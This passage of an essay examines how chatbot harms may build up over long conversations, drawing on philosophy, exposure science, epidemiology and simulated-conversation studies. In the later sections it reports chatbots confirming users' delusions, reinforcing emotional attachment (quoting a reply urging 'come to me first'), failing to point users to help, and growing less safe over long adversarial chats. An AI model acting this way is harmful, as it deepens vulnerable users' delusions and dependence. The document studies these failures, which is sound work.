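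The advantage appeared when Picano and Niyato made redirection less effective. The table compares the planner with a filter that keeps an estimate of the user's stage but looks only one turn ahead. The tolerance is 5 percent throughout.

| Redirection | Replies planned | Harm with filter | Harm with planner | Usefulness, filter / planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.675 / 0.670 |
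| Effective | 7 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.619 / 0.624 |
| Weaker | 2 | 17.8% | 2.7% | 0.629 / 0.625 |
| Weaker | 7 | 9.0% | 0.2% | 0.616 / 0.619 |

The reason is that the system can wait until trouble is close if a later reply can easily bring the user back, but otherwise it must also avoid leading the user toward it. This matches the arithmetic of fading harm and suggests that the case for looking ahead depends on how reversible dependence is in real people.

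The simulation cannot establish that. Picano and Niyato took some of its figures from studies of real conversations, including the assumption that a reinforcing reply makes escalation 7.4 times as likely as a neutral one. They found no published rate of escalation after a neutral reply, so they set the rate at 6 percent before adjusting for the type of user. A language model wrote the 1,500 messages from which they estimated how often each cue appears at each stage. They also checked the cue detectors on 177 real messages, but other language models supplied the labels they treated as correct. The planner's models of the user belong to the same family as the simulated users, which gives the planner a considerable advantage. Under one policy, nearly all simulated users go from using the AI as a tool to abandoning friendships within thirty messages, so the simulation does not realistically represent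 changes over weeks of a person's life. Picano and Niyato say that the method still needs validation on records of long-term use.

Even with perfect data, the safety bound would also fail to limit the total risk over a long conversation. It covers only the next eight turns, and the system checks it afresh every turn without deducting the risk already taken. If every block of eight turns carried a 5 percent risk, the risk over a hundred such blocks would be 99.4 percent. The simulated users fared far better than that, but the rule does not exclude such an outcome. A budget in the style of differential privacy would instead shrink as the conversation went on.

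### Can every step be acceptable when the sum is not?

The arithmetic was based on the assumption that each reply adds a little harm. A developer might object that no single reply makes a difference to anyone. Philosophers have argued about this defense for decades.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can advance it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so each week the money seems worth taking. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return it all to be rid of the device.

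Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes cases of harm to others. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses one button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and argues that each acts as wrongly as he used to.

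A company whose assistant sends one user two hundred replies is closer to Parfit's Bad Old Days case, because one agent is responsible for the whole series. Parfit can explain why each torturer in that case acts wrongly by the total effect of what he does, without deciding whether a single turn of the switch hurts. The Harmless Torturers case better fits a user who divides an evening among several companies' chatbots. Parfit offers two explanations of the wrong in that case: either imperceptible harms are real and add up, or each torturer is wrong to join a group that together causes great suffering. He believes in imperceptible harms but prefers to rely on the second explanation because fewer people dispute it. Most chatbot replies, unlike turns of a torturer's switch, also do the user some good.

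Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, argues against the claim that every step is harmless. He imagines a machine that causes discomfort at levels from 0 to 1,000, and his argument amounts to a choice between two lotteries. A fair draw picks a number from 1 to 1,000. In lottery A the victim gets the level drawn, and in lottery B the level just below it. Whatever the number, the victim could not tell the two results apart, so if single steps are harmless, A should be no worse than B. But A is obviously worse. Both lotteries give the same chances of levels 1 to 999, and the only difference is that A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of the horrible level 1,000 where B has the same chance of level 0.

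The developer's defense needs two claims that Elga concludes cannot both be true: that no step makes the victim worse off, and that an act is permissible whenever it is certain not to make the only person affected worse off. Elga's argument does not identify the harmful step, and he notes that on some views of vagueness there need not be a particular one. So a reviewer could accept the argument and still not know which reply to fail.

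*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) also rejects Quinn's reasoning. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) explains Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution, in which the man could try the settings many times and record how he describes each one. If he called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next 4 percent, that would be evidence of a real difference that he cannot feel on any single occasion. The same idea supports testing chatbots on large groups, which can reveal effects too small for any individual to notice.

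Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of smoking. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, there is no hidden tipping point and the choice is identical every time, yet a person who always prefers the next cigarette will probably still end up ill. They argue that a comfortable life is a vague project, like writing a good book. No particular day's work is essential to the book, but someone who never works will not write it. In the same way, the self-torturer's whole pattern of choices can be irrational although no single choice is. Elson objects in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their case fails if such projects are merely instances of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

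If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a reviewer could judge every reply correctly and the series could still be a mistake. Quinn proposed the obvious remedy, which is to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is hard to improve on as practical advice, but it raises a theoretical difficulty when the self-torturer reaches his limit, say setting 300. He would still prefer 301, and *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* points out that the prevailing theory of rational choice forbids him to give up something he prefers, all things considered.

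White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that an actual plan cannot be the whole explanation. A man who never makes a plan and drifts to 1,000 has broken no resolution, but he has plainly gone wrong. White proposes judging his choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted one. By this standard, a developer could not excuse itself by saying that it had never set a limit. It also could not defend the thousandth reply by showing that it resembled the 999th, if any reasonable plan would have called for a change long before.

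A developer is better placed than the self-torturer to keep to a limit, because it can choose between whole policies, such as changing course after 150 replies or never doing so, before any user is waiting for an answer. The exact number will be somewhat arbitrary, but that matters little if it falls within an acceptable range. In Quinn's example, however, the self-torturer can try all the settings at the start of every week and then return to where he was. He therefore knows what setting 1,000 feels like before he gets there and can judge roughly where to stop. A developer can't try out the effects beforehand in this way, and has to learn from people who have already had the exposure.

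## Measuring exposure and its effects

A mechanic in a badly ventilated garage can get a headache from breathing in carbon monoxide thousands of times, though no single breath causes it. Regulators manage such hazards by measuring exposure, which is the amount, intensity, timing and kind of a person's contact with a suspected cause. If the harms of chatbots build up in a similar way, developers could adopt both the practice of setting exposure limits and the research methods behind it.

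### Ceilings and averages

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, or NIOSH, uses three kinds of limit. A ceiling is a concentration that the air should not exceed at any time. A short-term limit applies to the average over 15 minutes. A time-weighted average covers a working day of up to ten hours, or eight hours in the legal limits that another agency, OSHA, enforces. For an eight-hour shift, the formula is

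average = (*C*₁*t*₁ + *C*₂*t*₂ + …) / 8

where *C* is the concentration during a period of *t* hours.

The current entry for the gas, NIOSH's *Carbon monoxide*, lists an average limit of 35 parts per million (ppm) and a ceiling of 200 ppm. A worker who spends eight hours in air at 60 ppm stays far below the ceiling but is well over the average limit. Four hours at 60 ppm and four at 5 ppm would be acceptable, because the average would be 32.5 ppm. Ten minutes at 250 ppm on a day of otherwise clean air would exceed the ceiling, although the average would be about 5 ppm.

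A safety rule applied to each chatbot reply without its history works like a ceiling limit, so it would allow exposure to 60 ppm all day. The running total described earlier could enforce an average limit, but only if someone had a way to measure the exposure.

Regulators choose between these limits according to how a substance causes harm. FEMA's *Occupational Exposure Limits* explains that ceilings and short-term limits are for substances that act quickly. ACGIH, an association of industrial hygienists, defines its average limit as a level that nearly all workers can be exposed to daily over a working lifetime without harm. According to ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, a short-term limit still applies when the day's average is acceptable. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would need a ceiling for weapon instructions and some kind of average limit for reassurance, and it would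 have to meet both.

### Concentration and time

The simplest measure of cumulative exposure is the sum of daily exposures, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_T, where *x*ₜ is the exposure on day *t* and *T* is the number of days. By this measure, an hour a day for ten days gives the same total as ten hours in one day.

Fritz Haber, who led Germany's research on poison gas in the First World War, used the same idea to compare gases. Haber's rule holds that the effect depends on concentration multiplied by time:

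*C* × *T* = constant

Ten minutes at 50 units should therefore do as much damage as fifty minutes at 10. Witschi (1999) uses the original animal experiments in *Some Notes on the History of Haber's Law* to show that the rule works for some poisons over some ranges. Hydrocyanic acid was an early exception. Cats died after two minutes at 500 milligrams per cubic meter, a product of 1,000, but survived forty minutes at 150, a product of 6,000, because their bodies could detoxify the poison when it arrived slowly. Haber's colleague Ferdinand Flury allowed for this by subtracting a constant *e* from the concentration, making the rule (*C* − *e*) × *T* = constant.

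When a poison's effects are irreversible, spreading out the dose may not help at all. Witschi describes a 1948 experiment in which rats received butter yellow, a cancer-causing dye. Tumors appeared after 34, 52, 95 or 350 days, depending on the daily dose, but the total dose was close to 1,000 milligrams each time.

Time can even make a given total more harmful. Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes (2020), in *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, use the more general formula

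*C* × *t*ⁿ = constant

where *n* = 1 gives Haber's rule. Suppose the concentration falls to a tenth. If *n* is 2, the poison needs only about 3.2 times as long to have the same effect, so a third of the original total is enough. If *n* is 0.5, it needs 100 times as long and ten times the total. In tests of neonicotinoid insecticides on aquatic animals, *n* was typically between 1.2 and 2.5, which Sánchez-Bayo and Tennekes attribute to molecules that bind permanently to nerve receptors. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* combines an exponent with a threshold concentration *C*₀, below which the poison has no effect: (*C* − *C*₀)^β × *t* = constant.

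Nobody knows *n* for reassurance from a chatbot. If most of the effect of each evening's session wears off by morning, short daily sessions could be far safer than one long session of the same total length. If a belief grows stronger each time someone repeats it, the daily sessions could be worse. The answer may also differ for each harm. Witschi reports that in ozone experiments, Haber's rule held for protein leaking into the lungs but failed for cell renewal in the airways under the same exposure schedule.

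### Pack-years and weighted sums

Epidemiologists often summarize a lifetime of smoking in pack-years, the number of packs a day multiplied by the number of years. Someone who smokes half a pack a day for 40 years and someone who smokes two packs a day for ten both have 20 pack-years, but their lung cancer risks differ. According to Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, the excess risk is roughly proportional to the daily amount multiplied by the fourth power of duration. By that formula, the first smoker's excess risk is about 64 times the second's (0.5 × 40⁴ = 1,280,000, compared with 2 × 10⁴ = 20,000).

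*Risk of lung cancer in relation to various metrics of smoking history* defends pack-years as a simple but powerful measure that is adequate for some purposes. In a pooled analysis in *The Burden of Proof studies*, the risk of lung cancer was about 5 times a non-smoker's at 20 pack-years and about 13 times at 51. Even a poor measure of dose will reveal an effect that large. The effects of chatbots are probably much smaller, so a poor measure could miss them entirely.

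A more flexible approach gives each past exposure a weight that depends on how long ago it happened:

*WCE*(*t*) = *w*(0)*x*ₜ + *w*(1)*x*ₜ₋₁ + *w*(2)*x*ₜ₋₂ + …

Suppose the weights for the current week and the three before it are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. One user chats for 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours in successive weeks, and another for 40, 30, 20 and 10. Both total 100 hours, but their weighted exposures are 61.25 and 32.5 hours.

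Researchers can estimate the weights from data instead of assuming them. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) reviewed 17 drug studies that did so. Eleven compared the method with conventional measures, and it fitted the data better in ten. The estimated weights also suggest how long an effect lasts. Doses of the sleeping pill flurazepam taken more than ten days earlier had no influence on falls, whereas steroid doses taken up to two and a half years earlier still had some association with infections. The weights can also change sign, as when a drug seems protective in the first days and harmful a week later.

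This approach would suit studies of chatbots well, since comfort might help a user tonight but cause problems a month later. *Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome* extends the approach to outcomes measured repeatedly, as loneliness would be. But the estimates need long records, because a four-week study can't estimate the influence of something said six months ago. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unstable when the effect is weak or data on older exposures are sparse.

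### The shape of the curve

A dose-response relation describes how the size or probability of an effect changes with the amount of exposure. Three simple shapes would lead to quite different rules. In the formulas, *D* is the dose, and *b* and *c* are positive numbers.

| Shape | Risk at dose *D* | Meaning for chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *a* + *bD* | Every extra hour adds the same risk |
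| Threshold at *D*₀ | *a* when *D* is below *D*₀, then *a* + *b*(*D* − *D*₀) | Use is harmless up to a point |
| U-shaped | *a* − *bD* + *cD*² | Some use is better than none, but heavy use is worse |

U-shaped curves are common for nutrients because both too little and too much can be harmful, according to *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority. Curves that change direction also occur with some chemicals. In *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, More, Benford and colleagues (2021) confirm such curves in certain studies and consider them particularly relevant to substances that act through the body's receptors. If the effects of AI use follow a curve like this, a developer who assumed a straight line could set a limit that prevents beneficial use.

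But people who choose a dose of zero are often unusual, and this can produce a U-shaped curve where none exists. Many studies have found that moderate drinkers have healthier hearts than non-drinkers, but *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data* points out that many of the non-drinkers are former drinkers who may have stopped because they were ill. Moderate drinkers also have better teeth, diets and incomes, according to *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality*, and alcohol is unlikely to be the reason. In a survey of chatbot use, the non-users could include people who quit after a bad experience or are too unwell to use a computer much.

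### When loneliness comes before and after use

Confounding is a misleading association between exposure and outcome, caused by something that affects both. Loneliness could be a confounder, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more and may also be more likely to lose touch with friends. Researchers usually address this by comparing people who are equally lonely, but that fails if using the chatbot also changes how lonely they are.

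Suppose 2,000 people take part in a two-month study. In the first month, a coin toss assigns each person to heavy or light chatbot use. By the end of that month, 60 percent of the heavy users and 20 percent of the light users are lonely. In the second month, everyone chooses how much to use the chatbot, and 80 percent of the lonely people use it heavily, compared with 20 percent of the others. By the end of the study, 50 percent of the people who were lonely after the first month have lost touch with their friends, compared with 10 percent of the others. How much people use the chatbot in the second month does not affect whether they lose touch.

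If everyone had used the chatbot heavily for both months, 60 percent would have become lonely. Half of those people and 10 percent of the rest would have lost touch with friends, or 34 percent overall (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10). If everyone had used it lightly, 18 percent would have lost touch. The true effect of heavy rather than light use is therefore 16 percentage points.

A researcher who compares the people who actually used the chatbot heavily in both months with those who used it lightly in both finds that 44 percent of the heavy users have lost touch, against 12 percent of the light users. This difference of 32 points is twice the true effect, because lonely people are overrepresented among those who kept using the chatbot heavily. If the researcher compares heavy and light users only among lonely people, the difference is zero, because half of each group has lost touch. The difference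 is also zero among people who were not lonely. Heavy use in the first month did its harm by making people lonely, so adjusting for loneliness removes that effect from the comparison.

Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) solve this with weights in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. Each person counts in proportion to 1 divided by the probability of the exposure they had, given their history. A lonely person had an 80 percent chance of heavy use in the second month, so each lonely heavy user counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. A person who was not lonely had a 20 percent chance, so each heavy user in that group counts as 1/0.2 = 5 people. The coin toss gave everyone the same probability in the first month, so that probability doesn't affect the comparison.

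| Use in both months | After month one | People | Weight | Weighted people | Of these, lost touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Lonely | 480 | 1.25 | 600 | 300 |
| Heavy | Not lonely | 80 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| Light | Lonely | 40 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Light | Not lonely | 640 | 1.25 | 800 | 80 |

The weighted figures are 340 out of 1,000 for heavy use and 180 out of 1,000 for light use, which gives the correct difference of 16 percentage points. The weighted population looks as it would if loneliness did not influence who used the chatbot in the second month.

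Ordinary adjustment can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose heavy chatbot use makes people lonely but doesn't make them lose friends, while bereavement causes both loneliness and the loss of friends. Among lonely people, light users will more often be bereaved, since heavy use can't explain their loneliness. They will therefore lose more friends, and an analysis that adjusts for loneliness will make heavy use appear to protect against losing friends. Robins and colleagues show that this kind of bias can arise even when the exposure has no effect on the outcome.

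### The model and its assumptions

For exposures that vary over many days, Robins and colleagues combine the weights with a dose-response formula. Let *a* be a whole history of daily doses, cum(*a*) their sum, and *Y*ₐ the outcome a person would have under that history. A marginal structural model might then be

logit Pr(*Y*ₐ = 1) = β₀ + β₁ × cum(*a*)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. It is "structural" because it describes what would happen if everyone had history *a*, and "marginal" because it describes the whole population. To estimate β₁, the researcher fits an ordinary regression in which each person has the weight

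*sw* = product over days *k* of Pr(*A*ₖ | earlier doses) / Pr(*A*ₖ | earlier doses, confounders up to day *k*)

Here *A*ₖ is the dose the person actually had on day *k*. The denominator makes the adjustment described above, and the numerator keeps a few people with very unlikely histories from dominating the result. A weighted sum can replace the sum cum(*a*).

Kurteva, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Different Modeling Approaches for Prescription Opioid Use*, used both methods to study the risk of death or a hospital visit possibly related to opioids among 1,511 patients discharged from hospital in Montreal. Current opioid users had almost four times the risk of non-users in the raw data, but 1.71 times the risk after weighting for patients' medical histories before and during the study. The weighted sums suggested that risk built up over about 50 days of use.

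These results depend on strong assumptions. The researcher must have measured everything that affects both later exposure and the outcome, which the data can't confirm. For chatbots, these factors might include a breakup, a lost job or a bad week at school, which users may not mention in the chat. The model that predicts exposure must also be correct. If people drop out of the study, the researcher must be able to predict who leaves from the data already recorded, because users who quit a chatbot or stop answering surveys may be the worst affected.

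The method also needs some people at each level of exposure in every situation. Robins and colleagues advise against using it for factory chemicals, because no worker who is off sick is exposed to them. A study of chatbots would have the same problem with hospital patients who have no phone.

The model has a less obvious restriction that may matter most for safety rules. Researchers can use it to test whether the effect differs by something recorded at the start, such as age, but not whether the effect depends on a condition that changes during the study. For instance, they cannot use it to test whether a long chat does more harm to someone who is lonely that evening, which a rule for answering such a person needs to take into account. Robins and colleagues recommend a different method, structural nested models, for questions of this kind.

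### Bradford Hill's considerations

When an experiment is impossible, epidemiologists often turn to a list by Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who helped connect smoking with lung cancer. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), he suggested nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal: its strength, consistency across studies, specificity, timing, dose-response gradient, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, support from experiments, and analogy with known causes. He wrote that none of the nine could settle whether an association is causal and that none was indispensable, although a cause must come before its effect.

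A dose-response gradient is weaker evidence of causation for chatbots than it was for cigarettes. In the two-month example, 12 percent of people with no heavy months lost touch with friends, compared with 25 percent of those with one heavy month and 44 percent of those with two. Half of the rise from none to two comes from lonely people choosing to use the chatbot more, even though the figures look like a textbook dose-response relation. Specificity doesn't help much either, since loneliness has so many causes. Evidence from timing and experiments is more useful. A researcher who measures loneliness before use begins can at least rule out later use as its cause, and an experiment can remove confounding entirely for whatever it randomizes.

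### What counts as a dose

A carbon monoxide meter measures the gas that causes the harm. For chatbots, researchers could measure exposure in several ways, each suited to a different theory of what causes the harm.

| Measure | Most relevant to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Lost sleep or time with friends | Everything in the conversation |
| Messages | Frequent checking and reassurance-seeking | Length and subject |
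| Share of personal talk | Emotional reliance | The total amount |
| Degree of flattery | Reinforced false beliefs | Whether the user believed it |

Minutes are the easiest measure of exposure to collect and probably the least informative. By that measure, someone who spends an hour debugging code has three times the exposure of someone who spends 20 minutes asking whether their sister has always hated them. If 5 percent of the first conversation and 90 percent of the second are personal, counting only personal minutes gives 3 and 18, which reverses the order. A researcher could also multiply the personal minutes by a flattery score, but that would assume, with little support, that flattery has no effect in impersonal conversations and that doubling it is equivalent to doubling the time.

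None of these would work for loss of skill. The relevant dose there might be the share of tasks that a person no longer attempts alone, which could reach 100 percent with a few minutes of use a day.

Users also influence their own exposure. A distressed user may ask for reassurance and get more of it, so the level of flattery in a transcript can be partly a symptom of distress. A developer can avoid this problem by assigning the level of flattery at random, as Kirk and colleagues (2025) did with how strongly an assistant sought a relationship. Randomly assigning how many minutes people spend with an assistant is harder, because they can ignore the instruction.

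AI models also keep changing, so a limit of 50 messages a day based on one model might be wrong for its replacement a few months later. Carbon monoxide stays the same, and NIOSH still recommends the limits of 35 and 200 ppm that its *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1972) proposed. People also differ in how they respond to the same amount of exposure. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

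### The experience with screen time and games

Screen-time researchers have already tried to measure exposure and its effects, using hours as the dose. In *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis* (2017), Przybylski and Weinstein used survey answers from about 120,000 English 15-year-olds and found that wellbeing was highest at moderate levels of use. On weekdays, it peaked at about 1 hour 40 minutes for video games and 4 hours 17 minutes for recreational computer use. The declines at high levels were small, and a single survey could not show whether screens had caused them. The lower wellbeing among teenagers who hardly used screens may also have other causes, since a teenager with no games or phone may be poor, ill or left out. Studies of non-drinkers' health raise the same doubt.

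Researchers then disputed the size of the association. Orben and Przybylski, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), analyzed three large surveys with about 355,000 participants. They ran thousands of defensible analyses rather than choosing one, and looked at the whole range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

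Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health, Especially Among Girls* (2022). They analyzed social media separately from television and girls separately from boys, and left out control variables that screen use might affect. They found a considerably larger association for girls using social media. Their point about control variables is sound in principle, as the two-month example shows, but leaving such variables out can reintroduce confounding. Neither side's surveys could determine cause and effect.

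A small share of explained variation also doesn't rule out severe harm to some users. Suppose half of a population uses a chatbot heavily and 2 percent of those heavy users suffer a one-standard-deviation drop in wellbeing. Heavy use would then explain only about 0.01 percent of the variation in wellbeing, but among 100 million heavy users, two million would be badly affected.

All these surveys asked people to estimate their own use, which people do poorly. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (2021), Parry, Davidson and colleagues combined 106 comparisons and found a correlation of only 0.38 between self-reported and logged use. If the errors were random, a true correlation of 0.20 between use and distress would shrink to about 0.08 in a survey. If distressed people tended to overestimate their use, the survey could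 show a link that did not exist. Chatbot companies can avoid this problem by using their logs, though each company has logs only for its own product.

For *Time Spent Playing Video Games Is Unlikely to Impact Well-Being* (2022), Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues obtained playing records from the publishers of seven games and surveyed nearly 39,000 players three times over six weeks. Even with these better logs, they found that changes in a person's playing time had little or no effect on later wellbeing. They estimated that a typical player would have to play about ten more hours a day to notice a difference. Players' motives mattered more. Those who played because they wanted to had better wellbeing than those who felt they had to. The study followed volunteers for only six weeks and logged only one game for each, so it is weak evidence about rare or slow harms.

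A later study covered more games and longer periods. In *Perceived Value of Video Games, but Not Hours Played, Predicts Mental Well-Being in Casual Adult Nintendo Players*, Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues compared the wellbeing of 703 American adults with their play across 150 games. Hours played did not predict wellbeing over any period up to a year, but players' views on whether gaming fitted well into their lives did. Those views may reflect wellbeing as much as affect it. Still, two studies with good records of hours found that hours were the wrong measure, which is a reason to doubt any chatbot limit set only in minutes.

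*Electronic Screen Use and Children's Socioemotional Problems* (2025), by Vasconcellos, Sanders and colleagues, combined 117 studies that followed children over time. More screen use predicted slightly more emotional and behavioral problems later, and children with more problems went on to use screens more. This two-way relationship makes ordinary statistical adjustment unreliable, and one would expect to find it among lonely chatbot users too.

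Chance has occasionally let researchers avoid the problem of confounding. When game consoles were scarce during the pandemic, Japanese shops sold them by lottery. Egami, Rahman and colleagues compared winners with losers in *Causal Effect of Video Gaming on Mental Well-Being in Japan 2020–2022* (2024) and found that owning a console improved wellbeing. Winning did not depend on how lonely people were, so the researchers did not need to measure every possible confounder. A chatbot company could run a similar comparison by giving a new memory feature to a random half of its users first and asking both halves how their lives were going.

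## Tests with simulated long conversations

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint in JMIR Mental Health, Morrin (2026) argues that mental-health risk in chatbot use often builds up over a long dialogue, while most safety tests grade one reply or the end of a short scripted conversation. Morrin compares this with medical training, where examiners judge a trainee doctor's safety over a whole interview with an actor, typically dozens of turns (a turn is one message and the reply), rather than by a single line. Many chatbot tests stop after five turns. OpenAI has run one of forty, but harmful spirals can take hundreds of turns over days or weeks.

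Morrin proposes these steps toward clinically relevant tests:

1. Evaluate the whole dialogue, with at least five turns and preferably more.
2. Report results turn by turn, including when the chatbot first confirms a delusion or enables harm, when it first points the user to help, and whether it keeps doing so.
3. Check short tests against longer ones, for instance through occasional extended conversations or complete transcripts from real users.
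4. Question people after they chat about how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, and follow up on their sleep and behavior.
5. Set up clinical surveillance, in which doctors report suspected cases, patients donate transcripts with consent, and researchers link these to health records.

Simulated users can help with the first three steps. The last two steps need real people because, as Morrin points out, two users can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

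### How the tests work

In most of these tests, one language model plays a user with a given vulnerability, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third grades the replies. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, created thirty user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had clearly failed. The grader scored each reply and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

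Scores for concerning behavior rose as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models had also played the users and graded the conversations, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.90, still lower than any other model's in the main test. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the grader's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41, so expert ratings are not a firm standard either.

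The average score of the individual replies correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. This suggests that a grader who knew what to look for could find most of the problems in these conversations by checking each reply separately. Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns. A reviewer applying a per-response rule would therefore have had an obvious reply to reject, unlike in the weekly quarrel. But the simulated users were trying to provoke such replies, so the test provides little evidence about harm from replies that any reviewer would pass.

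### Delusion and attachment

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of conversations to isolate the effect of a delusion. Both conversations in a pair moved over 16 turns from casual chat to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others, but in one the user also held a delusion, such as that the AI was sentient. The researchers based thirty fictional users on features of forty reported cases and generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

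GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of turns, while the four open-weight models did so in 41 to 61 percent. The delusion also made some models less likely to direct the user to help. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66 percent of conversations without a delusion and 22 percent of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37 and 11 percent.

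These models recognized the distress. When the researchers had them assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88 percent of the final turns with a delusion. The failures tended to follow a run of replies that had accepted the user's premise. In conversations with a delusion, the models intervened less often after longer runs (a correlation of −0.44), while in other conversations they intervened slightly more often. The correlation doesn't prove that accepting a premise causes later failures. If accepting a premise does cause them, a per-response rule could become stricter as the current run grows, which would require storing only the run's length.

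In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) studied attachment in simulated users who start with ordinary requests, such as a computer science student with a homework question or a recent widower making small talk. Over up to 12 turns, the user treats the chatbot more and more like a person, grows attached to it, relies on it for decisions, or does all three. In a control version, the user does none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models, and graders scored each reply on seven signals from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment).

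When the user did all three, six of the eight models reinforced the attachment significantly more than in the control version. The exceptions were the two Claude models. A reviewer could fail one of the top-scoring replies without seeing the rest of the conversation. That reply, from Grok 4.1 Fast, began, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments."

The size of the problem depended heavily on which model did the grading:

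| | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4 | Graded by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score in the control version | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Models that were significantly worse when the user did all three | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Highest model's average divided by the lowest's | 7.1 | 2.4 |

The two graders ranked the eight models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. A developer could therefore use this test to choose between models, but not to set a limit on how much reinforcement is acceptable. Singh and colleagues likewise treat the ranking as the reliable result and say human raters still need to check the scores.

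### Whether length itself matters

In most of these tests, the user's messages become more alarming as the conversation goes on, so a bad reply at turn 12 may be a reaction to the twelfth message alone or also to the eleven before it. Aquilina and colleagues varied how quickly the user's distress grew, and this had no detectable effect on average results. But all their conversations had 16 turns, so they could not test the effect of a much longer history.

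Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, come closer to isolating it. They used real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The model under test receives up to 20 messages from a transcript and writes the next reply. The researchers score this reply and discard it, so the next test uses the original conversation again.

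When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. An extra 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behavior. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. A weakness of this method is that the tested model has to continue a conversation that another model, usually GPT-4o, helped to create, and its own replies might never have led the conversation to that point.

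Models can also become less reliable over long conversations that aren't about mental health. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models in long adversarial conversations. They found that the models' rates of safe responses dropped from between 85 and 100 percent on the first turn to between 15 and 44 percent by the end.

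A turn-by-turn record shows when a model changes course, but people still have to judge when it should. In a thirty-message script about a man sliding into psychosis, Sterna and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated his state as a clinical matter on day 3, GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. They consider day 3 premature, since the man had mentioned only stress, poor sleep and worries about surveillance by then. Recognizing a clinical problem also didn't guarantee that a model would protect him. Both GPT-5.1 models eventually settled on a clinical view, but neither ever advised him to step away from the chatbot.

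### Thirty simulated days

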